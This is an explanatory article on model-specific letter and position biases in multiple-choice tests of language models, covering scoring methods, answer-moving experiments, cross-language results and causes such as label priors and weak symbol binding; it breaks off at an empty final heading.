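# Systematic, model-specific biases in multiple-choice evaluations of language models

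## What does a multiple-choice test of a language model measure?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers often test one with multiple-choice exam questions. A script checks the model's picks against the correct answers, and the score is the share it got right. The wrong picks have patterns. Some models tend to pick answer A, some tend to pick the longest answer, and two models with the same score may get quite different questions wrong. Researchers study these patterns as biases of the individual model, partly because they distort scores and partly because they give clues to how a model chooses.

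Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914, and credit its later spread through schools to machines that could mark the answers. The format is also used for language models because it is easy to mark. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, chose it for the test known as MMLU because free-form writing is hard to grade and had no standard measure. Comparing one letter with another takes almost no effort, so results can be compared on a scale that essays would not allow. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), for example, analyses the answers of 4,272 models to the same 13,232 MMLU questions.

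A multiple-choice test measures only whether a model can tell a right answer from the wrong ones beside it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) criticizes the format for this. A model may do well on such a test without being able to produce the answer unaided, and most users want it to produce answers. Balepur and colleagues count 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as multiple choice, and estimate that only about 7% of the requests people send to ChatGPT ask it to evaluate or compare anything.

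### One question, as the model receives it

A typical prompt looks like this:

> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about science.
>
> Which property of air does a barometer measure?
> A. speed
> B. pressure
> C. humidity
> D. temperature
>
> Answer:

The four possible answers are the options. The letter in front of an option is its label, and its place in the list is its position. "Pressure" is the key, the option the test makers marked as correct, and the other three are distractors. An option's label normally matches its position, since A comes first. An evaluator who wants to separate the two has to change the usual format, for example by lettering the list from D to A or removing the letters. The prompt ends after "Answer:" so that a letter is the natural continuation.

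The question usually comes after few-shot examples, which are solved questions in the same layout, each ending with its correct letter. Hendrycks and colleagues placed up to five of them before each test question, and five is still customary for MMLU. The examples mainly show the model what form an answer takes. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 article from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many openly available models, explains that a model with a worked example in its prompt is less likely to continue with a word that isn't an answer. A zero-shot prompt has no such examples.

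Four sets of questions recur throughout the research:

- MMLU has 15,908 questions with four options each, in 57 subjects that run from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- MMLU-Pro, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, built as a harder successor, has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines and up to ten options per question; 83% of the questions have all ten.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the selection, both expert annotators answered each of them correctly and most skilled non-experts did not.
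- ARC, the source of the barometer question, has 7,787 school science questions, typically with four options. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, put 2,590 of them into a Challenge set because two simple word-matching programs had both failed on them.

The strongest models now answer almost every question correctly on some of these tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public listing of test results, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in autumn 2026 with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. A bias that acts only when a model does not know the answer is hard to detect in seven questions, and easier to detect with harder questions or weaker models.

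### How an evaluator reads the answer

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The tester must choose one of several ways to turn those probabilities into an answer.

The scoring method that takes the least computation is to compare the probabilities of the answer letters as the first output token. Hendrycks and colleagues counted whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's choice. This method ignores the rest of the vocabulary. In an example from Hugging Face, the most probable next word is "Zygote", but the correct letter is more probable than the other three letters. The model earns a point if the evaluator compares letters, but not if the model has to generate the letter. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports a switch to generated letters because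 many companies, including Anthropic, did not give outsiders the probabilities.

Another way is to compare the probabilities of the full option texts. In the cloze version the model receives the question without any list, and the evaluator computes how probable each option would be as the continuation. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, define the score of an option as a sum over its tokens:

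score(option) = Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the option)

Each additional token lowers the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage. One remedy is to divide the sum by the number of characters. Another is to subtract the option's log-probability without the question, which removes the advantage of common phrases. Cloze scoring gives the model no letters or positions to prefer, but it introduces preferences for length and wording, and how much of these remains depends on the remedy. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for these tests, points out that cloze scoring also fails on options such as "none of the above". Qian and colleagues also include a hybrid in which the model receives the options without labels and the evaluator scores their full texts.

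The best scoring method for a model depends partly on its size. Qian and colleagues found cloze scoring more informative for models with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while lettered questions became competitive for models with seven billion or more. A small model may complete "A barometer measures" with "pressure" and still fail to choose "B" when "pressure" is option B. In Hugging Face's comparison on MMLU, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the letters alone, and 48.8% when it compared the probabilities of each letter together with its full option text. For the smaller Falcon-7B, the same change raised the score from 25.4% to 35.0%.

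The remaining way is to let the model write a reply and then search it for an answer. In direct answering, the reply begins with the letter. With chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning first, so a parser has to find the letter in a long text. Chain of thought helps most on questions that need several steps. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that it improved GPT-4o's result on MMLU-Pro by 19%.

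Parsers differ in ways that can affect counts of how often a model chooses each letter. Wang and colleagues' parser looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, tries a second pattern, and if both fail picks an option at random. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, gives no points for a badly formatted reply, and as a result three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, well below what blind guessing would earn. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the company Liquid AI, lists six patterns in order of priority and a rule to skip phrases like "A: Let's think step by step". Without that rule, the parser could record an A that the model never chose, making the model appear to prefer A.

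Some evaluators use a second language model to extract the answer from a reply. To test these methods, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four people read 1,000 replies from eight models with one to eight billion parameters. They measured each method's agreement with the human readings using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 when agreement is perfect. Pattern matching scored 97.9 when the prompt prescribed a format and 84.3 when the model reasoned first. They also tried two extraction models, and the one with the higher average agreement dropped from 98.4 to 89.7. Part of the difficulty is that a model may argue for C and then end with "Answer: A". A model's first-token letter can also differ from its written answer.

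When a model writes a response, the evaluator also sets its temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature and runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond to average out this variation. Averaging does not remove the effects of differences in set-up. Epoch AI's mean score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 55%, give or take 3 points, compared with a published figure of 65%, and Epoch AI attributes the gap to the evaluation settings.

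### Knowledge, guesses and habits

A multiple-choice score should be compared with the chance level, which is the average score from blind guessing. Chance is 25% with four options and about 11% on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten. A single set of blind guesses can score above or below that average. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 four-option questions, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a score of 28% is no evidence of knowledge.

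Evaluators often put tests with different chance levels on one scale by computing (score − chance) / (1 − chance), which turns 40% on a four-option test into 20%. The calculation comes from school testing. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) explains that early test makers assumed a pupil either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. With four options, three wrong answers then imply one correct guess, so the marker subtracts a point for every three errors. A pupil with 40 right and 60 wrong out of 100 gets 20 points, or 20%.

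This know-or-guess picture is a useful starting point, but it describes real test takers poorly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called its assumption "usually totally implausible". People often have partial knowledge. In one of Frary's examples, an examinee who can rule out one of four options on each of 15 questions should get five right by guessing among the rest, compared with fewer than four by guessing blindly. People also have false beliefs, and someone who is sure that a wrong option is correct does worse than someone who guesses.

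Guesses are not spread evenly across the answer positions either. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) found in *Guess where* that people answering single questions prefer the middle positions to the outer ones by as much as three or four to one. A model may also favor certain positions when it guesses, and this can leave its total score unchanged. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and, on the rest, picks A 55% of the time and B, C and D 15% of the time each. It scores 60 + 40 × 0.55 = 82% on questions where the correct answer is A and 66% on the others. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it averages 70%, the same as if it guessed evenly. If 40% of them are at A, the preference adds 2.4 points. An evaluator can detect the preference only by sorting the questions by the position of the correct answer or, better, by asking the same questions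 with the correct answer in each position in turn.

The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Response Sets*, uses Lee Cronbach's definition from the 1940s of a response set as a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer differently when the same content is presented in another form. Bias in a language model is similar. It is a tendency tied to something irrelevant, such as an option's letter, that persists after a change that should not matter. For example, a model biased towards D still favours D after the options are shuffled.

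Suppose a model answers the barometer question with D, "temperature". If repeated runs give B, then D, then C, the error is largely random noise. If the evaluator moves "temperature" to the top of the list and the model still picks it, the model probably holds a false belief about barometers, which is ordinary ignorance. If the model keeps picking D whatever option is there, it is biased toward the letter or the position. A preference for an option's wording is harder to detect because, like a false belief, it leads the model to pick the same text wherever it appears. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to rephrase the option without changing its meaning. All of these tests need many questions, since a model may guess D twice on a single question by luck.

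A bias is model-specific if it recurs when the same model meets new questions and other models do not share it to the same degree. Equal accuracy is little evidence that two models share a bias. If each scores 70% on a hundred questions, they may have missed the same thirty questions or sixty different ones, and even when both miss the same question, they may choose different wrong answers. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 results on MMLU-Pro, 01.AI's Yi-large and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet finished 1.3 points apart overall, yet Yi-large was almost 16 points ahead in mathematics and more than 21 points behind in psychology. Such differences may only reflect what each model knows. To show that a bias causes them, an evaluator has to hold the questions fixed and change only the option letters, the option order or the wording.

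## Which answer letters and positions do different models favour?

Two groups of researchers ran this kind of experiment in 2023, changing only the order of the options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to pick, for each question, the order that helped the model most and the order that hurt it most. The gap between the two scores ranged from 13 to 74 percentage points. On abstract algebra, GPT-4 scored 57% with the options in their usual order, 80% with the most helpful order for each question and 27% with the least helpful.

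Such a gap is poor evidence that a model favours one position. A four-option question has 24 possible orders. If a model gives the correct option and a wrong one almost equal probability, it will often choose the correct one in some orders and the wrong one in others, and the question then counts in full towards the gap. This happens even if the model leans towards A on one question and D on the next. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed the gaps to both uncertainty and position. They found larger gaps on the question sets where the models made more errors, and more than 60% of the order-sensitive questions for GPT-4 were also order-sensitive for InstructGPT.

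Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used a simpler test that does show which position a model favours. They moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question and measured accuracy again. Meta's LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2% in the original order, 74.2% with the correct answers at C and 60.9% with them at D. LLaMA-30B trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points in the original order but led by 3 points when every correct answer was at A.

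### The answer-moving test

To run the answer-moving test, an evaluator moves the key of every question to A, puts the distractors in the remaining places and records the model's accuracy. The barometer question would then begin with "A. pressure". The evaluator repeats the run with every key at B, then at C, then at D. The questions and options stay the same, so a model without selection bias should score about the same each time. The spread is the difference between the best run and the worst:

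spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

The model in the earlier example, which prefers A when it guesses, scores 82% when the correct answer is always A and 66% when it is always B, always C or always D, so its spread is 16 points.

Zheng and colleagues also measure how unevenly a model does across letters by the standard deviation of its recalls, which needs only one run, with the questions in their original order. The recall of a letter is the share of questions with their correct answer at that letter that the model gets right. If the recalls are 82, 66, 66 and 66, their average is 70, and the standard deviation is √((12² + 4² + 4² + 4²) / 4), or about 6.9 points. A model with recalls of 78, 78, 62 and 62 has the same average and the same 16-point gap between its highest and lowest recalls, but a standard deviation of 8, because every recall is 8 points from the average. GPT-3.5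 Turbo had a standard deviation of 5.5 points on MMLU and 3.3 on ARC.

The single run takes less compute, but it compares different questions. If the questions whose correct answer is C are harder, the model will seem biased against C. The answer-moving test rules this out but takes four times as much compute. As long as A always comes first, neither measure can distinguish label bias from position bias, so both measure selection bias, the combined effect of the two.

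Chance also affects both. With 1,425 questions and an accuracy of 80%, each run has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so chance alone could produce a spread of a point or two.

A less obvious problem is that the spread depends on how often a model guesses. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, then

spread = share of questions guessed × (pick rate of the favourite letter − pick rate of the least favoured letter)

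The example model guesses on 40% of the questions, and when it guesses it picks A 55% of the time and each other letter 15%, which gives a spread of 0.40 × (55 − 15) = 16 points. A stronger model that guessed on 10% of the questions with the same preference for A would have a spread of only 4 points. A small spread in a strong model is therefore weak evidence that the model guesses evenly.

### Eight models on MMLU

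*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the answer-moving test to eight newer models: five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (1.7 to 235 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion), DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The questions were the 14,042 in MMLU's test set. (The paper prints 14,052, but its total of 56,168 prompts is four times 14,042.) All models ran at temperature 0 with any built-in thinking mode switched off.

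The researchers used four kinds of prompt, with direct answering or chain of thought and with or without five few-shot examples. To get a chain of thought without examples, they added "Let's think step by step". These are the spreads in percentage points:

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Chain of thought, no examples | Chain of thought, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
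| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less bias. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, fits this pattern well, with the largest spread in three of the four columns. Among the other seven models, size and spread are only loosely related. With direct answering and no examples, Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the spread of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the spread of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. The mid-sized Qwen3-32B has the smallest average spread over the four prompts, at 3.8 points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4.

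Architecture may account for some of this. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of them. That could be why Qwen3-30B is much less steady than Qwen3-32B with five examples. But it would not explain why Qwen3-8B does better than Qwen3-235B, which uses about 22 billion parameters per token. Even if the bias declined consistently with size, we would not know whether larger models guess more evenly or just guess less often.

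Few-shot examples had a large effect on some models. With direct answering, adding five examples raised the spread of Qwen3-1.7B from 15.3 to 56.9 points, and its accuracy fell by the full 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. It must have been answering A to most questions. The spread of DeepSeek-V3.2, the smallest without examples, rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points. Li and colleagues suspect the examples caused this, because the correct letters in them may be unevenly distributed. Zheng and colleagues had seen a similar change in LLaMA-30B, which avoided C without examples and favoured it with five. A model's favourite letter therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a report of that letter is incomplete without the prompt.

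Chain of thought reduced the spread for most models. Without examples, it cut Qwen3-235B's spread from 12.1 points to 2.7 and DeepSeek-V4's from 8.1 to 1.5, but GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose slightly. With five examples, it reduced the spread of every model except GPT-5.2, whose spread rose from 2.2 points to 8.1, the highest of any model in that setting. Li and colleagues describe the bias under chain of thought with examples as consistently low, which is true of the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models but not of GPT-5.2.

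In the 2023 experiments, chain of thought did little to reduce the bias. It lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's standard deviation of recalls on MMLU from 5.5 to 4.5 points and left it almost unchanged on ARC. The model's accuracy also barely changed, so the written reasoning probably didn't help it work out many answers it would otherwise have guessed.

### Other languages

Li and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, using a translated version of MMLU. They took 25 questions from each of the 57 subjects, or 1,425 per language, and used chain-of-thought prompting without examples. The English column repeats the result from the full set.

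| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
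| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

For every model, the average over the four other languages is higher than the English figure. Some of that increase comes from the smaller samples, because chance differences can only widen a spread. Sample size could fully explain DeepSeek-V4's increase from 1.5 to an average of 2.6, but the double-digit figures are far too large to be explained this way.

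A model's spread in English is a poor predictor of its spread in other languages, and no language produces a large spread in every model. GPT-5.2 has a spread of 20.8 points in Chinese but no more than 6 in any other language. Qwen3-32B has a small spread in four languages but one of 29.5 points in Arabic, the largest in the table.

Isolated jumps like these could also come from the scoring. A parser that wrongly recorded some Arabic replies as A would raise accuracy when the correct answer is at A and lower it at every other position. Someone would have to read the replies to tell this apart from a model's own preference, because the spread in accuracy alone is not enough.

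### Thinking models

Some models are trained to write out long reasoning before every reply, which developers call thinking. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as almost immune to position bias, a claim they tested on multiple-choice questions with only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, both from one developer. DeepSeek-V4 already showed little position bias with ordinary chain of thought, and thinking lowered its accuracy. The evidence for the general claim therefore comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3.2, where thinking did reduce the bias.

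*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) covers more developers with a weaker test. Ku gave eight thinking models 1,037 five-option questions from the American law school admission test, then repeated the questions with the options shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before shuffling and 98.7% after, Claude Opus 4 97.9% and 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.6% and 98.5%. However, shuffling leaves the correct answers spread over all the letters, so a model that favours A gains on some questions and loses on others, and its total can stay the same. These models also made so few errors that a letter preference would have had very few chances to affect their answers.

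The two weakest models in Ku's experiment are more informative. These models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and scored 57% and 63%. Shuffling the answer options changed whether they were right on 25 to 30% of the questions, with about as many answers becoming right as becoming wrong. Yet the letters they chose did not differ significantly from an even distribution. Models that make this many errors would normally show a strong preference for one letter if they had it, so the result gives some support to the idea that long reasoning evens out the choice of letters.

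Results from questions without a correct answer are mixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effects of an answer's position and of the words "yes" and "no" in moral questions. For Claude Opus 5, the position effect went from −0.094 with reasoning off to +0.017 at the maximum setting, where zero means no effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it shrank from −0.127 to −0.061. Claude Sonnet 5 started with a smaller effect, −0.039, which shrank to −0.007 with a little reasoning. Two Gemini 3 models from Google, tested only with a high level of reasoning, leaned slightly in the opposite direction.

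In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, chain of thought made the bias worse. Four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters chose between economic alternatives, with and without explaining their reasoning first. The estimated position effect rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3-8B it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. Differences between the models are a more likely explanation for the contrast than the lack of right answers, since the moral questions had none either. The Claude models were trained in long reasoning, while most of these small ones only followed an instruction to explain themselves and may have argued for an option they already favoured.

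### Which letters the models pick

Strong models rarely guess. To get around this problem, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave 19 models only the four options from questions in Ukraine's examination for appellate judges and asked which option was most likely to be correct. Without the question, most of the models could do little better than guess.

Three of them also took the answer-moving test in this form, on 400 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D, a spread of 52.8 points. The spread was 18.0 points for Amazon's Nova Pro and 8.5 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 recognized about half of the correct options even without the questions, so it had less need to guess than the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 74% on these 400 questions when they are included in the prompt, and that score doesn't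 reveal its strong preference for the last option.

For the full set of 8,128 questions, Ovcharov reports how often each model picked each letter. These are the percentages for 13 of the 19 models:

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 44 | 22 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 24 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 32 | 29 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 26 | 24 | 26 | 24 |
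| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 | 24 | 29 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 59 | 29 | 10 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 28 | 31 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 21 | 31 | 43 |
| Ministral 8B | 2 | 25 | 45 | 29 |

The most common bias was against A, which 14 of the 19 models picked at most 17% of the time, although it was the correct answer to 29% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, picked A almost every time. The most even model was gpt-oss-120b, which used the four letters about equally even though it was right only 27% of the time and so was guessing on nearly every question. The even figures for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to interpret because both recognized many correct options, so their choices partly follow the answer key.

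These percentages come from a single ordering of the options. If the examiners tended to put their most convincing distractors at C or D, even an unbiased model would pick those letters more often. The answer-moving test rules this out for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but nobody has checked most of the other models.

Knowing a model's developer does little to predict which letter it favours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leans towards D and Claude Haiku 4.5 towards B. DeepSeek R1 leans towards D, while DeepSeek V4 Pro picks B more than half of the time. The two Llama models have nearly opposite preferences. Zheng and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern within a family among the 20 models they tested in 2023, even where the models shared the same training data. Further training can also change the preference. Falcon-40B did best when the correct answers were at C, and its instruction-tuned version did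 best when they were at D. A single model's preference did, however, carry over across subjects. LLaMA-30B leaned towards A and B on several question sets, and GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned towards C and B.

When models can read the question, the letter they avoid is more often D. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) built a test from Chilean examinations for teachers. They moved the correct answer to a target position by swapping it with the option there, leaving the other two options in place. Some models did noticeably worse with the correct answer at D, while others showed no clear preference. Three of the six models in the 2023 comparison, LLaMA-30B, Vicuna-33B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, also had their lowest accuracy with the correct answer at D. Li and colleagues report that their models generally did best with the correct answer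 in first position.

This seems to contradict the avoidance of A in the Ukrainian questions, but the tests used different models, languages and prompts, any of which could explain the difference. Hiding the question may also matter, because a model that can read the question may settle on a plausible first option, while a model that sees only the four options has nothing to judge the first one against. No experiment has yet tested the same models both ways, so a preference found with hidden questions may not hold on an ordinary test.

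### When models write the questions

Teachers and test makers also use language models to write multiple-choice questions, and the model then places the correct answer. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write 200 questions in each of five school subjects and 16 on each of 30 news articles. Five models that accept images also wrote questions about pictures. Every model placed the correct answers unevenly, and almost all put too few at D.

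Llama models preferred A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models used B and C most. Llama-3.1-8B put 47.9% of its correct answers at A and Llama-3.2-3B put 47.1%, compared with 13.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini models' preference for the middle positions resembles that of people when they guess.

The answer position a model favours when writing questions doesn't reliably predict the one it favours when answering them. Llama 3.1 8B favours A for both. But Qwen3 models tend to write questions with the answer at B, and Qwen3 32B spread its guesses on the Ukrainian questions almost equally over B, C and D. Gemini 3 Pro rarely puts the answer at A when writing questions, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked A slightly more often than any other letter when answering them.

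Preferences also varied by subject. In mathematics, most models tended to put the correct answer at A. Most models had stronger preferences in history and geography than in mathematics. Tang and colleagues measure unevenness by adding up how far each letter's share is from 25%, which gives 0 for a perfectly even distribution and 1.5 if every answer has the same letter. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.19 in biology and 1.11 in history.

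The researchers also asked the models to write questions without letters in front of the options. Nine of the ten models then put the correct answer first more often than before. DeepSeek's thinking model did so in 55.2% of its questions, up from 28.5%. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, put the correct answer third in almost half of its questions. Lettering the options thus seems to make models less likely to put the correct answer first, at least when they write the questions.

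The position of the answer may be partly settled before the model writes any options. Tang and colleagues recorded models' internal activity as the models wrote the question, and trained a small program to predict from it where the correct answer would end up. Its predictions were better than chance for every model they examined. They then took 200 questions for which Llama-3.2-3B had put the answer at A, and shifted the model's internal activity in the direction typical of questions with the answer at B. At the best setting, the answer moved to B in about 22% of cases. Random shifts of the same size moved it in 8 to 10%. Some of the shifts also changed the question or produced a wrong answer, so this method cannot adjust the position separately from the content.

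When a test's correct answers cluster on one letter, models that tend to guess that letter score higher. If 47.9% of the correct answers were at A, as in the tests Llama-3.1-8B writes, the example model that prefers A would score almost 74% instead of 70%. Telling models to balance the letters when writing questions helped the stronger ones, and DeepSeek's thinking model and Gemini 3 Pro became almost perfectly even on the news articles, but smaller models still had difficulty following the instruction. Test makers can avoid the problem with any model by shuffling the options after the questions are written.

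## Why do models favour particular letters and positions?

The answer-moving test cannot separate label bias from position bias, so Zheng and colleagues added two experiments. In one, they shuffled the letters, so a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Because B could then appear at any position, any remaining preference for B had to be label bias. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, which left only position bias.

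Nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's selection bias seems to come from the option labels. On MMLU, the standard deviation of recalls was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. On ARC, the figures were 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. Using other symbols did not reliably reduce the bias. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 3.8 points with the numbers 1 to 4 and 6.8 with lower-case letters.

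The other models were less uniform. These are some of the standard deviations on MMLU, in percentage points and without few-shot examples:

| Model | With letters | Without letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 11.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Zheng and colleagues found that removing the option letters lowered the standard deviation by 6.4 points on average across 20 models. They conclude that label bias is the main cause and that position bias also contributes, though irregularly. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B kept most of their bias without the letters, and two Llama 2 models became slightly more biased. Zheng and colleagues suggest that label bias and position bias had partly cancelled out in those two.

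Both experiments are confounded. Removing the letters also changes the method of answering, because the evaluator has to score the open models on the full option texts. Average accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and by 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. Shuffling the letters makes the prompt unusual, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU dropped from 67.2% to 63.9%.

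### A head start for some letters

Zheng and colleagues describe label bias as a head start. Before the content of the options counts for anything, some letters are already more probable than others:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option behind that letter)

Suppose a model's belief in the barometer question is 40% for "pressure" at B, 30% for "temperature" at D and 15% for each of the others. If its prior is 40% for D and 20% for each other letter, multiplying belief by prior gives 0.08 for B and 0.12 for D, so the model answers D. If its belief in "pressure" were 70%, with 10% for each distractor, the products would be 0.14 for B and 0.04 for D, and it would answer B. The same prior therefore changes the model's answer only when the question is hard for it.

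The experiments fit this account. Zheng and colleagues estimated the prior and divided it out, a correction they call PriDe. This mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence, usually to its previous second choice. The formula assumes the prior is the same whatever the options contain, which can only be roughly true. In practice, the estimated prior also includes position bias, because each letter normally appears in the same position. The formula also doesn't explain how the model acquired the preference.

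### Matching letters to options

A model may recognize the right option and still give the wrong letter. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call the ability to connect an option with its label "symbol binding". In their example, OpenAI's GPT-3 had to choose between pizza, lollipops and French beans. It gave A the highest probability both when A was pizza and when they reversed the list so that A was French beans.

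To compare models, they presented each of 100 science questions with its four options in all 24 possible orders and counted how often a model gave its most common answer to that question. A model that ignores order scores 100%, while one that always answers A scores 25%, because each option appears at A in a quarter of the orders. GPT-2 and a small version of InstructGPT scored close to 25%. OpenAI had made Codex by training GPT-3 further on code, and the large InstructGPT by training it further on following instructions. Both were about twice as consistent as GPT-3.

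The difference had a large effect on scores. On the full set of 500 questions, GPT-3 got 41.4% right when it had to give a letter and 57.4% with the best form of cloze scoring. Codex got 83.0% with letters and 65.6% with cloze scoring. Robinson and colleagues suspected that training on code improves binding, since programs constantly refer to items by a name or a number. But CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 with further training on code, did barely better than GPT-2, so training on code was not enough by itself, at least for a small model.

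Consistency across orders is an imperfect measure of binding, because a model that is undecided between two options may also look inconsistent. Weak binding does not explain why a model prefers A to D, but it probably reduces the influence of the options' content, so that a small preference for one letter can decide the answer.

Fine-tuning provides a more direct test. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) compares several training objectives for Llama 2 7B. After training on the letters alone, the model had an accuracy of 61.6% when the correct answers were at A and 33.5% when they were at D, a spread of 28.1 points. Three objectives intended to strengthen binding cut the spread to between 8.6 and 17.4 points. Accuracy in the original order stayed between 43.2% and 44.0%, so the bias fell without the model becoming noticeably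 better at the questions. This supports weak binding as a cause, although the new objectives may also have directly changed how likely the model was to choose each letter regardless of the answer's content.

### Where the network settles on a letter

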